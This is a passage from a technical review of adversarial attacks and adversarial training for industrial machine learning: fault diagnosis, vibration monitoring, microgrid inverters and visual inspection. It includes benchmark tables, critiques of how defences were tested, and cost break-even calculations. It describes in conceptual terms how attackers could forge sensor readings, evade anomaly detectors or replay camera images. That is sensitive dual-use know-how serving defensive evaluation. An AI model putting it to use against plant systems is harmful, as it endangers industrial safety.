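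*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and restore an image before classifying it. One seemed robust to attacks that used gradients through the compressor, but it collapsed under black-box attacks and attacks that used approximate gradients. Another lost little robustness under the same attacks, and attacks using its true gradients were usually the most effective or nearly so, which suggests that its robustness was genuine. It is worth testing a filter in front of a plant's network with both black-box and approximate-gradient attacks before crediting it with stopping an attack.

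### Reading a claim of robustness

Someone buying a "hardened" model, or reading a paper about one, can ask:

- What changes could the attacker make, in physical units, and to which signals?
- Which attacks did the testers run, with how many steps and restarts and in which software?
- How did an ordinarily trained network of the same design score under the same attacks?
- Did any black-box or surrogate attack do better than the white-box ones?
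- Did the adaptive attack cover the whole system, with its filters, thresholds and votes?
- How many separate fault runs did the system detect under attack, fault by fault, and how many false alarms did it raise on clean data?
- If the claim is a certificate, what are the norm, the radius and the share of records covered, and will the plant run exactly the system that the proof describes?
- Has anyone who didn't build the defence tried to break it?

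## Fault diagnosis from process and machine data

Pozdnyakov and colleagues ran what is probably the most detailed test of adversarial training on process data. Adversarial training was the only defence that worked against all six of their attacks. It also lowered accuracy on clean data by 13 points, which is a large loss for a plant that may never be attacked.

### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

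The data come from the extended version of the Tennessee Eastman simulation, with 28 faults, 100 runs per fault and 2,000 time steps per run. Each of the three networks receives the last 32 readings of all 52 variables and classifies the process as normal or as having a particular fault. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) has two fully connected layers and 3.5 million weights. The gated recurrent unit network (GRU) processes the window one time step at a time, carrying a memory forward, and has about 205,000 weights. The temporal convolutional network (TCN) slides filters along the time axis and has about 152,000 weights. Their accuracies on unperturbed data were 0.89, 0.91 and 0.90 respectively.

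All six attacks used a budget ε between 0.015 and 0.3 in standardised units. The simplest moves every value up or down by ε at random. Two others are FGSM and PGD, and two more, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), search for the smallest change that flips the label. The sixth generates FGSM examples on an MLP surrogate and applies them to the target model.

At ε = 0.06, PGD cut the accuracy of the undefended networks to between 0.42 and 0.47. Random noise of the same size cut it to 0.76 for the MLP and about 0.55 for the other two. The effect of random noise is more surprising, because random errors on many inputs should mostly cancel. For a pressure sensor with a standard deviation of 10 kPa, 0.06 is 0.6 kPa, less than the ordinary error of many transmitters. The networks are probably this sensitive because faults cause large swings in the simulated variables, inflating the standard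 deviations, while the readings themselves carry little noise. The networks could then learn fine patterns that even modest noise destroys.

Noise tolerance is a more basic requirement for a fault-diagnosis network than security. The benchmark does not include a network trained on randomly perturbed readings, so it cannot show how much of the improvement from adversarial training comes from noise tolerance alone.

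### What adversarial training cost

Pozdnyakov and colleagues trained the TCN on equal amounts of clean and attacked data. They either fixed ε at 0.1 or drew it at random for each record from values up to 0.3.

| Attack used in training the TCN | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 0.90 |
| FGSM, varied ε | 0.78 |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 0.78 |
| PGD, varied ε | 0.77 |

FGSM training at a single ε did not appear to reduce clean accuracy, but the network remained vulnerable at budgets of 0.05 and 0.2. The failure at 0.05 means the network wasn't robust at 0.1 either, because every change allowed at 0.05 is also allowed at 0.1. It had learned to handle FGSM's full-sized step and little else, which resembles catastrophic overfitting. Clean accuracy fell once the training attacks varied enough to prevent this.

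PGD training with varied ε produced a robust network. Under PGD at ε = 0.3, the TCN had an accuracy of 0.73, compared with 0.29 without a defence. Its lowest accuracy under any of the six attacks was 0.72, and the MLP and the GRU were similar, with lowest accuracies of 0.71 and 0.72.

The TCN therefore lost only five points between clean data and the worst attack, whereas image networks typically lose 30 or 40. Quite different defences also brought its clean accuracy close to 0.77. Rounding each reading to one of four levels gave 0.76, and passing the readings through a noise-removing network gave 0.77. Perhaps about three quarters of the records contain deviations large enough to survive all these defences, while the rest can be classified only from fine detail that the defences remove.

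If so, the loss may be concentrated in particular faults. Suppose that 30% of the records are normal and the rest are spread evenly over the 28 faults, so that each fault accounts for 2.5%. A drop of 13 points could then mean that the network no longer recognises five of the faults, or that it recognises all 28 slightly later, which would be far less serious. The paper reports only overall accuracy, so readers can't tell which happened.

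*Attack and Defense* (Zhuo, Yin and Ge, 2022), an earlier benchmark on the same process, reported that "weak" adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under attack with a negligible loss of clean accuracy. This result is more favourable than that of Pozdnyakov and colleagues, but the two may be compatible. PGD training at ε = 0.1 already lowered the TCN's clean accuracy by 12 points, and tripling the largest budget lowered it by only one more, so most of the loss arises below 0.1. Pozdnyakov and colleagues did not train at a smaller fixed budget, which might improve robustness with little loss of clean accuracy. But their FGSM run shows how easily weak training can appear to do this, so an engineer should test any such setting with PGD at several budgets.

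Zhuo, Yin and Ge found black-box attacks nearly as strong as white-box FGSM. Results were similar in the newer benchmark, where the surrogate attack at ε = 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0.46 to 0.50, compared with 0.44 to 0.51 for FGSM. A universal attack, which adds one fixed pattern to every record, did little more harm than random noise in the 2022 study. An intruder who can't compute a new change for each record is therefore much less dangerous, unless the network is as sensitive to noise as those described above.

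### Defences that depend on the attack

The benchmark's other defences appear effective against some attacks and useless against others. The autoencoder reconstructs each window from a noisy version before diagnosis. Quantisation rounds every reading to one of 32 levels. Gradient regularisation penalises outputs that change quickly with the input, and defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of the first. Pozdnyakov and colleagues propose combining FGSM training at ε = 0.1 with rounding to 256 levels. The table shows the TCN's accuracy at ε = 0.3.

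| Defence | Clean | FGSM | FGSM from surrogate | PGD | Lowest of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| PGD training, varied ε | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Autoencoder | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Quantisation | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Gradient regularisation | about 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Defensive distillation | about 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
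| Combination | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The two approximate values are accuracies under the weakest random noise, because the paper gives no clean figure for those defences.

Defensive distillation scores 0.87 under FGSM using the network's own gradient, but only 0.26 when FGSM uses a surrogate's gradient. Random noise also lowers the score much further than the first attack, to 0.42. This is clearly gradient masking, and Pozdnyakov and colleagues describe the method that way. A supplier who tested only with FGSM and PGD on the network itself would have reported distillation as the best defence in the table, with no loss of clean accuracy.

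The ranking also changes under C&W. *AADMIP* (2024), a software tool paper by the same researchers, compares defences under C&W alone and recommends quantisation at nearly every budget, with adversarial training better only near ε = 0.1. Under FGSM, however, the quantised TCN falls to 0.29. The tool paper also recommends gradient regularisation for the TCN, but in the benchmark C&W reduces the regularised TCN to 0.05, well below the undefended network, so at least one of the two accounts needs correcting.

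### Did the attacks allow for the rounding?

The benchmark paper describes no attack adapted to quantisation. The example in AIRI's *FDD Defense*, the code library the researchers released, attaches the attack to the diagnosis network rather than to the defended system around it. If the experiments did the same, the attack computed its gradients as though no rounding took place.

The scores support the same conclusion. At ε = 0.06, the quantised TCN kept an accuracy of 0.69 under PGD, 0.59 under FGSM and 0.54 under FGSM examples crafted on a surrogate model, although PGD should be the strongest of these attacks and the surrogate attack the weakest. DeepFool and C&W left accuracy at its clean value of 0.82.

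A small calculation suggests why DeepFool and C&W failed. If the 32 levels cover eight standard deviations, they lie 0.25 apart. A shift of 0.06 then moves about 24% of readings to the next level and leaves the rest unchanged. Rounding therefore concentrates the attack in fewer readings, but the average change is still 0.06. DeepFool and C&W stop as soon as they find a tiny change that flips the label of the unrounded record, and rounding then undoes most of that change. An attacker who knew about the rounding would continue until the rounded record had the wrong label.

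An approximate gradient, which Athalye and colleagues recommend for such steps, solves this problem. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) uses one for rounding inside a network, and PGD could use one here.

This matters less for the combined defence than it first seems. Under the same assumption, 256 levels are only 0.03 apart, so rounding does little to a change of 0.06 or more, and the defence is mostly FGSM training at one budget. PGD at ε = 0.06 already reduced the accuracy of the combined MLP to 0.54 and the GRU to 0.62, even though Pozdnyakov and colleagues claim good protection against most attacks except PGD at large ε. The TCN's accuracy under the surrogate attack rises from 0.70 at ε = 0.03 to 0.74 at 0.3, but the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does. Its true accuracy under attack at 0.3 is at most 0.42, and an adapted attack could well show that it is lower.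 No later study appears to have run one by October 2026.

PGD training shows none of these signs. The white-box attacks harm the network slightly more than the surrogate attack and the noise do, and its accuracy never rises with a larger budget. The network's scores are still upper limits, because the paper doesn't report the number of PGD steps or any restarts. This version of PGD was not always strong. On the undefended MLP at ε = 0.3, it left an accuracy of 0.46, compared with 0.31 for the surrogate attack and 0.24 for C&W.

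The tables contain at least one probable mistake. The undefended MLP has identical scores under DeepFool and C&W at all 11 budgets, which is unlikely for two different algorithms. The quantised MLP's accuracy under PGD goes from 0.53 to 0.74 and then to 0.38 as ε rises, and the middle value looks like a misprint. Neither affects the main comparison, but the differences of one or two points between defences deserve little weight.

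### The attacker in the benchmark

The benchmark leaves out most of the limits an attacker would face in a plant. It uses a single ε for all 52 variables, enforces no mass balance or rate limit, and attacks each 32-step window separately, so one reading could take up to 32 different false values. In these respects the benchmark's attacker is too powerful, and accuracy under attack may be higher in a real plant than the benchmark reports.

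In another respect the attacker is too weak, because none of the benchmark's attacks forges a single sensor by a large amount. *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* (Zhuo, Shardt and Ge, 2022) studies an attacker who may change only one variable. The attack uses a Jacobian matrix, which records how strongly each output depends on each input, to choose a variable whose forgery is hard to notice when an operator views the data on a two-dimensional plot or similar projection. It succeeded about as often as the strongest gradient attack on all variables on the Tennessee Eastman data, and more often on a set of steel-plate faults.

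Training on these one-variable examples defended against the attack and, according to the researchers, also improved the classifiers' accuracy, in contrast to the 13-point loss above. Altering one variable leaves the other 51 intact, so the network can learn to rely on several sensors without giving up their fine detail. An engineer whose threat model contains one exposed transmitter may therefore lose much less accuracy by making the network robust than the main benchmark suggests. But neither study shows whether a network trained against small changes to all variables resists a large change to one, or the reverse.

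### The break-even point

Let c be the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses, g the accuracy it gains under attack, and p the share of records that an attacker alters. Let C be the cost of an error under attack, measured in ordinary errors. Adversarial training pays if

$$p\,g\,C > (1-p)\,c.$$

For the TCN under PGD at ε = 0.3, adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data from 0.90 to 0.77 (c = 0.13) and raises accuracy under attack from 0.29 to 0.73 (g = 0.44). If all errors cost the same, the training is worthwhile only when the share of records attacked, p, exceeds 0.13/(0.13 + 0.44), or about 23%. No plant would keep running with that much of its data forged, so average accuracy alone never justifies the training. If an attacker alters one record in a thousand, an error under attack must cost about 300 times as much as an ordinary one for the training to be worthwhile.

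| Defence compared with none | Attack | c | g | Break-even share, equal costs | Required cost ratio at one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | PGD, ε = 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 28% | 380 |
| PGD training | PGD, ε = 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 23% | 300 |
| PGD training | C&W, ε = 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 20% | 250 |
| Combination | PGD, ε = 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 7% | 80 |

The combination has the lowest threshold because it loses so little clean accuracy. That row is also the least reliable, because the undefended TCN's clean accuracy varied by about a point between runs, as much as the combination lost, and the gain was measured against attacks that may not have accounted for the rounding.

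With a reading every three minutes, a plant produces 175,200 records a year. If one in a thousand is attacked, that is 175 records, or a single attack lasting just under nine hours. PGD training would prevent about 77 wrong diagnoses during that attack and cause about 22,750 during the rest of the year. If an ordinary wrong diagnosis costs €20 in staff time, the extra errors cost €455,000, and the training pays only if it prevents at least that much damage. At a reactor, the damage prevented could easily exceed that. If the plant expects only one such attack in 20 years, however, the training has to prevent about €9 million of damage.

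### What average accuracy leaves out

The calculation applies the benchmark accuracy to a year of plant operation, where it almost certainly doesn't hold. Every simulated run contains a fault, while a real plant runs normally most of the time. The most important question is whether the extra errors are false alarms during normal operation or misclassifications during faults.

Suppose the plant is faulty 1% of the time, and adversarial training makes the network misclassify an additional 13% of the faulty records but no more of the normal ones. This causes about 230 extra errors a year instead of 22,750, and the required cost ratio falls from 300 to 3. If the extra errors are false alarms instead, the plant gets about 60 a day, and the operators will switch the network off long before any attack occurs. The same drop in average accuracy could lead to either outcome.

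Average accuracy also treats all wrong labels equally. Mistaking one kind of valve fault for another lowers it as much as mistaking a fault for normal operation, although in the first case the operator still knows that something is wrong. Hiding a fault from the network may be harder than making it confuse two faults. Zhuo, Yin and Ge found that fault detectors, which only decide whether the process is abnormal, were inherently more robust than fault classifiers, and that strong adversarial training protected the detectors well. The undefended TCN's fall from 0.90 to 0.29 may therefore come mostly from the network mistaking one fault for another.

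A plant could therefore use two models: a detector with strong adversarial training to decide whether anything is wrong, and an ordinary classifier to suggest which fault it is. During an attack, the operator would lose diagnostic accuracy but still get the alarm. The published figures support this idea, but they don't come from a test of it, and the plant would first have to measure the detector's false alarm rate on its own data.

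Finally, an intruder times the errors for the hours when a missed fault does the most damage, and needs the deception to last. Seventy-seven correct diagnoses spread over nine hours would probably expose the attack, but the same number would be useless if they all came at the end, after the damage was done. Counting the fault runs detected in time would distinguish these two cases, which have the same average.

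### Vibration from bearings and motors

There is less evidence on rotating machinery, and much of it concerns attacks. Two studies use vibration data from Case Western Reserve University, recorded 12,000 times a second. The data has ten classes, one for healthy bearings and nine for bearings with damage of three sizes in three places. Many networks classify them almost perfectly, so the data is a convenient target for attacks but a poor guide to difficult diagnoses.

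*Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* tested six networks on windows of 2,048 readings. Each network had at least 99.4% accuracy on clean data. FGSM caused errors in 66% to 98% of cases, depending on the network, and PGD in 92% to 99.95%. The study reports the size of each attack as the ratio of the signal's energy to the energy of the change, on a logarithmic scale. These ratios convert to changes with about 1% to 3% of the signal's energy for FGSM and 13% to 25% for PGD.

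PGD therefore had roughly ten times as much energy to work with, so its higher success rate is weak evidence about how the two algorithms compare. A change with 20% of the signal's energy has a typical amplitude of 45% of the signal's, which is hard to call imperceptible. Even that figure understates the change relative to the signal's variation, because the study scales readings to between 0 and 1, and the constant offset counts towards the signal's energy.

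Attacks in the study rarely made a faulty signal pass as normal, which was again harder than making it pass as another fault. Most of the misclassified records were assigned to four of the fault classes. When the attacker had to produce a chosen label, PGD succeeded in at most 31% of cases on five of the networks and in 96.5% on the sixth, AlexNet. AlexNet was the only network without a normalisation layer, and adding one made it harder to attack.

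It is doubtful whether normalisation protects a network. On one of the five networks, a one-dimensional convolutional network, FGSM produced the chosen label in 19% of cases and PGD in none, although PGD's changes had about five times the energy. PGD is a multi-step attack and would normally beat the one-step FGSM, so this result suggests that the gradient was masked or PGD was badly tuned.

In *RES-HD*, Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2022) tested attacks that an outsider could build on a surrogate model and transfer to the target. They trained a convolutional network as the surrogate, generated adversarial examples against it with ε = 0.1, and fed them to nine other models. On data from the sensor at the motor's drive end, two recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM, kept about 70% and 66% of their clean accuracy, respectively. Three hybrids that contained the surrogate's convolutional structure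 kept only 36% to 43%. Attacks transfer best between similar designs, so a plant that uses a popular published architecture makes it easier for an attacker to build a surrogate.

The best result, about 81%, came from hyperdimensional computing. This method turns each window into a vector of about 10,000 numbers and compares it with one stored vector per class. It trained up to 25 times faster than the neural networks. But nobody attacked it directly. Its encoding uses sines and cosines, which have usable gradients, so a white-box attack would be easy to write and could give a very different result.

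Neither study tried adversarial training, so an engineer who wants it for a vibration monitor has to test whether it helps on the machine's own data. The energy measure is a sensible starting point for the threat model, since shaking a sensor takes physical energy. Limiting the perturbation to 1% of the vibration's energy, with the offset removed, gives an L2 budget of a tenth of the signal's norm. Spread evenly over 2,048 readings, this budget changes each by 10% of the signal's typical amplitude, but concentrated in a single reading, it allows a spike of 4.5 times that amplitude. Damaged bearings often produce short impacts, so the budget also needs a limit on each reading, or the training attack will forge an impact.

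### A microgrid that rehearses old attacks

The most recent of these studies applies adversarial training to power electronics. *Cyber-Resilient Fault Diagnosis Methodology in Inverter-Based Resource-Dominated Microgrids with Single-Point Measurement* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a small grid with four inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to an alternating-current network. Each inverter has six electronic switches, and any of the 24 can fail by staying open. The diagnosis uses only voltage, active power and reactive power at the single point where the small grid meets the main grid.

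The system computes fractional derivatives of the three signals. These lie between a signal and its ordinary rate of change, and they depend on earlier readings as well as the latest one. The system uses two versions, one that emphasises fast disturbances and one that emphasises slow drifts. One classifier then identifies the faulty inverter, and a second identifies the faulty switch.

Training starts with normal data and moves on to four kinds of falsified data, in order of assumed difficulty: a constant offset, noise, the replacement of some readings with old ones, and the replay of a recorded signal. The algorithm also generates PGD examples with ε = 0.1. It stores earlier attacks and mixes them back in so that the network doesn't forget them as training continues. The hardest 20% of samples count a second time in the loss, with a weight that rises from 0.1 for offsets to 0.5 for replay.

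The simulation produced 5,600 samples, of which a fifth served for testing. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | No attack | 10% offset | 5% noise | 20% of readings replaced | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.7 | 96.6 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 95.7 |
| Without extra weight on hard samples | 95.1 | 94.3 | 90.2 | 87.5 | 92.0 |
| Without fractional derivatives | 93.8 | 92.6 | 88.1 | 85.3 | 90.4 |
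| XGBoost (decision trees) | 93.7 | 93.3 | 88.9 | 83.9 | 91.2 |
| Convolutional network | 92.0 | 90.5 | 85.8 | 80.1 | 88.9 |

The full method loses 3.9 points when an attacker replaces a fifth of the readings, while the convolutional network loses 11.9. With about 1,120 test samples, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The extra weight on hard samples explains part of the gap, since the method loses 7.6 points without it. The extra weight also raises accuracy when there is no attack, so here the training shows no obvious conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy.

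However, these figures don't measure adversarial robustness in the sense used for the Tennessee Eastman benchmark. All four test attacks are fixed disturbances that don't depend on the network's weights, and the network was trained on the same four kinds. The ordinary decision trees lose only 0.4 points under the offset attack and 2.5 under replay, so those two attacks are mild. Wang, Yu and colleagues trained with PGD but report no test accuracy under PGD attack.

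The comparison also omits the full method without adversarial training. Every reduced version in the table keeps adversarial training, and the methods that lack it also lack the fractional derivatives and the two-stage classifier. The fractional derivatives alone account for 7.5 points under replacement. The PGD examples and the memory of old attacks could account for anything from none to most of the remaining advantage, and two more training runs on the same simulation would be enough to find out.

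## Visual inspection of products

Results from ordinary photographs may not carry over easily to inspection cameras. An image of a bad part may differ from one of a good part only by a faint line, and many plants have hardly any images of bad parts to train on.

A plant with enough recorded defects can train a classifier to label each image as good or as having a particular defect. PGD training works on this classifier without changes. Where defects are rare or unpredictable, engineers instead train an anomaly detector on good parts only. The detector scores each image by how little it resembles the good parts, and the plant rejects parts that score above a threshold.

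An attacker can raise the anomaly score of a good part so that the plant scraps it, or lower the score of a defective part so that the plant ships it. The training set contains no abnormal examples from which to generate the second attack, as was also true of the sensor-data detectors that Erba and colleagues studied.

### The Philips and Iber-Oleff study

*Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) describes tests on classifiers in the EU research project STAR. The images came from a Philips factory in the Netherlands and from Iber-Oleff, a Portuguese company that makes car air vents. All the reported accuracies are for one Philips product, the upper part of a baby's soother.

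The undefended network classified between 93% and 98% of the soother images correctly. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool each cut its accuracy below 30%. NewtonFool, which gradually lowers the network's confidence in the label it predicted, reduced accuracy only to 84%.

The researchers compared adversarial training with four filters that clean an image before classification. Feature squeezing reduces the number of grey levels, JPEG compression discards fine detail, spatial smoothing blends neighbouring pixels, and total variation minimisation rebuilds a smoother image from some of the pixels. The first three restored accuracy to 98% under the DeepFool attack, but total variation minimisation failed.

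Rožanec and colleagues then write that all the defences failed against FGSM and PGD, but also rank adversarial training as the best defence. A difference in terminology probably explains this. *Towards Robustifying Image Classifiers against the Perils of Adversarial Attacks* (Anastasiou, Karagiorgou and colleagues, 2022), a fuller account of the project's method, uses "defense algorithms" to mean the four filters and puts adversarial training in a separate category. If the later text uses "defences" in the same way, only the filters failed. However, the later text gives no accuracy for adversarial training, so readers can't tell how much better it was.

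### How strong were the tests?

Anastasiou and colleagues used two other sets of Philips images. One has 592 images of a decorative shaver part, with flow lines or marks as defects. The other has 3,564 images of printed logos, some printed twice or with gaps. Adversarial training recovered more accuracy than the filters on average, but the way the team tested it does not establish how robust it really is.

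The researchers generated adversarial examples against the ordinary network, then trained a second network on these and the clean images. They compared the two networks on adversarial examples but did not describe a new attack on the second network. It may have learned only to recognise attacks made for the first network, whereas standard adversarial training keeps generating new examples against the network being trained.

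The perturbation budgets were also very large. On images scaled from 0 to 1, the paper lists an ε of 1.0 for FGSM and 0.3 for PGD. With a budget of 1.0, an attack can change any pixel to any value, so no defence could succeed against the strongest attack. But the researchers describe FGSM's effect on their example images as slight, so the listed setting may not have produced those images.

A PGD budget (ε) of 0.3 is about 77 of the 255 grey levels. By the 2ε rule, two images then stay distinguishable only if some pixel differs by more than 153 levels. If a flow line is 20 levels darker than the surrounding plastic, no network can reliably detect it against a budget above 10 levels, because the attacker could fade the line on a flawed part and draw a faint one on a good part until the two images match. Engineers can therefore set an upper limit on ε from the contrast of the faintest defect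 that matters.

DeepFool's changes, by contrast, are so small that rounding can undo them, as it probably did in the Tennessee Eastman tests. The feature-squeezing filter in the 2022 paper kept 256 grey levels, as many as an ordinary greyscale image file, so it could only remove changes smaller than half a grey level. If the soother tests used the same setting, saving the attacked image as an ordinary file might have been enough to defeat DeepFool.

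The researchers converted the logo images to black and white before classification and attacked the converted images. An intruder at the camera would have to alter the original images, and the conversion would remove most small changes. Good prints make up 76% of the logo images, so the classifier could miss most defects with only a small drop in overall accuracy.

Anastasiou and colleagues also trained a "discriminator" that labels each image with both its defect and whether someone has attacked it. It did well against strong attacks such as PGD, but each experiment used a single attack method for both training and testing. The paper describes no adaptive attack on the discriminator.

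### COBRA: training on artificial defects

For anomaly detectors, Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, supply the missing defects by damaging images of good parts. Their method, COBRA, works as follows:

1. Distort the good images in several ways, such as shuffling their quarters, pasting a piece elsewhere, rotating them or blurring them heavily. Train a small network to recognise which distortion each image received.
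2. Use this network's internal features to model what good parts look like.
3. Apply at least two random distortions to each good image. If the model says the result could still be a good part, at a 5% significance level, try again.
4. Train the detector on the good images, the artificial defects and adversarial versions of both, which ten-step PGD generates during training.
5. In use, compare a new image with all the good training images. The less similar it is to the closest one, the higher its anomaly score.

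Step 3 matters because some distortions are harmless. A rotated screw, for example, is still a good screw. Without this check, the detector's score on clean images from MVTec AD, a collection of 15 kinds of industrial product and surface, fell from 89.1% to 76.0%.

These scores are AUROC values. The AUROC is the probability that a random defective part gets a higher anomaly score than a random good one, so guessing gives 50%.

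Step 4 uses a contrastive loss, which teaches the network to give similar images similar features. The ordinary version pulls an image towards a lightly altered copy of itself and pushes it away from every other image in the batch. In anomaly detection, this also pushes good parts away from each other, which is unhelpful. COBRA changes the loss to

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_+/t} - e^{s_-/t}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/t}},$$

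where $s_+$ is the image's similarity to its altered copy, $s_-$ its similarity to the artificial defect made from it, and t a constant. The sum covers the copy and all the other images in the batch. The ordinary loss lacks the term with $s_-$ in the numerator.

Suppose t = 0.5 and a good part has a similarity of 0.9 to its copy, 0.6 to another good part and 0.3 to its artificial defect. Under the ordinary loss, reducing the similarity to the other good part by 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.144, while the same reduction for the defect lowers it by only 0.076. Training therefore favours separating the two good parts. With COBRA's loss, the reduction for the other good part still lowers the loss by 0.144, but the reduction for the defect lowers it by 0.254. The formula is undefined when the defect is more similar to the image than the copy is, so an implementation needs a rule for that case.

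### What COBRA gains and loses

Mirzaei and colleagues tested the detectors with 1,000-step PGD, using ten random starts and a budget of 2/255. The attack raised the scores of good parts and lowered those of defective ones. The table gives AUROC in per cent, first on clean images and then under attack. VisA is another set of product images, and DAGM contains artificial textures with defects.

| Detector | MVTec AD | VisA | DAGM |
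|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore, a standard detector | 99.1 / 7.2 | 95.1 / 2.7 | 93.6 / 1.9 |
| ZARND, an earlier robust detector | 71.6 / 30.1 | 71.8 / 24.9 | 64.5 / 17.2 |
| COBRA without adversarial training | 95.2 / 5.8 | 78.1 / 2.3 | 90.8 / 4.8 |
| COBRA | 89.1 / 75.1 | 75.2 / 73.8 | 82.4 / 56.8 |

Adversarial changes of two grey levels nearly reverse PatchCore's ranking of good and bad parts, whereas COBRA still ranks most pairs of good and bad parts correctly. Adversarial training lowers COBRA's AUROC on clean images by 3 to 8 points. A plant that switched from PatchCore to COBRA would lose more, 10 points on products like those in MVTec AD and 20 on products like those in VisA, because COBRA starts from a weaker detector.

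The artificial defects account for much of the robustness. Without them, COBRA's AUROC on MVTec AD was 57.6% on clean images and 10.8% under attack. Cutting a piece out of the image and pasting it elsewhere, with no other distortions, raised these to 86.2% and 70.8%. An engineer could therefore try this one distortion before building the full system. Mirzaei and colleagues say that COBRA works best on texture defects, so a missing clip in an Iber-Oleff air vent might be a harder case.

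COBRA's protection weakens quickly as the perturbation budget grows. On MVTec AD, its AUROC under attack falls to 56.1% at 4/255, not much better than guessing, and to 34.2% at 8/255. Training on this dataset took 95 hours, compared with nine hours without adversarial training. This is close to the eleven-fold increase that the K + 1 rule predicts for ten steps.

Results also vary widely between products. Under attack, the AUROC falls from 100% to 88.8% for bottles and from 74.2% to 36.4% for screws. For carpet, the attack raises the AUROC from 60.7% to 84.9%, although an attack should only lower it. The AUROC also rises on MNIST, from 39.9% to 99.3%, when the digit 1 is the normal class. The published averages include these values, so they are not misprints. Capping carpet at its clean score would lower the MVTec AD average only from 75.1% to 73.5%, but the attack clearly did not work properly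 on carpet, and it may have been too weak on other products as well.

### Stickers and robots

Neither the Philips tests nor COBRA's include printed patches, which need a test of their own.

It is hard to hide a defect from an anomaly detector with a sticker. COBRA learns to reject images with a pasted square 10% to 50% as wide as the image, and a sticker looks much like such a square. The attacker would need a pattern that makes the part look more normal, and would also have to find the defective parts before they are inspected. A patch on the lens or the glass in front of it would affect every part, but a daily picture of the empty fixture could reveal it. Getting good parts scrapped is much easier, since almost any sticker on a good part is a defect.

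Robots often use object detectors, which find each part in an image and draw a box around it. An attack can make a part disappear, give it the wrong label or move its box, so the attack used in training has to raise the loss for all three errors. Label accuracy does not measure the box's position. If one pixel covers 1 mm and the gripper tolerates an error of 5 mm, moving the box by ten pixels makes the robot miss a part that the network has labelled correctly. A more useful test is to count how many parts the robot can still pick up under attack.

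### Three points on a line of 10,000 parts

Suppose a line makes 10,000 parts a day, of which 100 are defective. The ordinary classifier correctly classifies 98% of both good and defective parts, so it rejects 198 good parts and misses two defects. After adversarial training, its accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of good and defective parts falls from 98% to 95%. The effect on the line depends on how the additional errors divide between rejected good parts, which cost €2 each, and shipped defects, which cost €100 each.

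| Where accuracy falls | Extra good parts rejected per day | Extra defects missed per day | Extra cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally on both | 297 | 3 | €894 |
| Only on good parts | 594 | 0 | €1,188 |
| Only on defective parts | 0 | 6 | €600 |

In the first case, the loss costs about €224,000 over 250 working days. Rechecking the extra rejected parts at 20 seconds each takes one person 99 minutes a day. At a wage of €30 an hour, rechecking cuts the annual cost to about €87,000.

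Suppose an attacker hides every defect from the ordinary network, while the hardened one still catches 70 of the 100. Adversarial training then saves €7,000 per day of attack. To cover its cost, undetected attacks would have to total 32 days a year, or about 13 with the rechecking.

In the first case, the hardened network misses 750 more defects a year than the old one in normal operation and catches 70 more on each day of attack. The training therefore can't pay for itself with fewer than 11 days of attack a year, however much a defect costs. For a dangerous defect, the engineer should set the rejection threshold so that the hardened network catches as many defects in normal operation as the old one, and accept more scrap. The extra errors in normal operation then fall only on good parts, and a single day of attack a year justifies the training if a shipped defect costs more than about €4,200.

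COBRA would cost far more on this line. With the threshold set to catch 95% of defects in MVTec AD, it wrongly flagged 18.5% of the good parts, which would be about 1,830 parts a day here. Under attack, it wrongly flagged 36.8% of the good parts.

### Securing the camera first

Anastasiou and colleagues describe a logo inspection system at Philips that takes each picture inside a light box and classifies it on an industrial server. Staff train the network on a second server and copy it to the first by hand. In the threat model, an attacker can reach the camera or either server.

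An intruder with access to the industrial server or its connection to the camera has easier options than computing an adversarial example, and adversarial training prevents none of them. On the server, the intruder could replace the network or change its output from "reject" to "accept". Between the camera and the server, the intruder could replace the current image with an old picture of a good part.

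Putting the camera on its own data network and strictly controlling who can change the model file make all of these attacks harder. The camera can also sign each image together with a running number, so that the server can refuse altered or repeated images. These measures don't lower clean accuracy, and in the example above they would cost no more than adversarial training with rechecking if they came to €87,000 a year or less.

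Signing fails if the intruder controls the camera, because the camera will then sign false images. The plant can check the whole system inexpensively by passing a few known defective parts down the line in every shift. If the system accepts them, something is wrong, whether an attack or a dirty lens. This check would usually limit an undetected attack to about a day, well below the 11 days above, although an intruder who recognised the test parts could let the system reject them and stay undetected.

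Adversarial training is more useful against attacks that these controls can't prevent. A supplier who wants bad parts to pass inspection can alter the parts' surfaces without touching the plant's network, and the changes will appear in the camera's images. Defending against this requires training on printed patterns, coatings and changes in lighting, rather than on the two grey levels of pixel noise used to test COBRA.

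## Detectors of attacks on control systems

Intrusion detectors for control systems usually have few abnormal examples to learn from, like the inspection systems that train only on good parts. They also decide as often as every second, so a small rise in the false alarm rate can overwhelm the operators. Evidence on adversarial training for these detectors is limited, and none of the studies discussed here applied PGD training to a neural detector on plant data.

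### How a learned detector watches a plant

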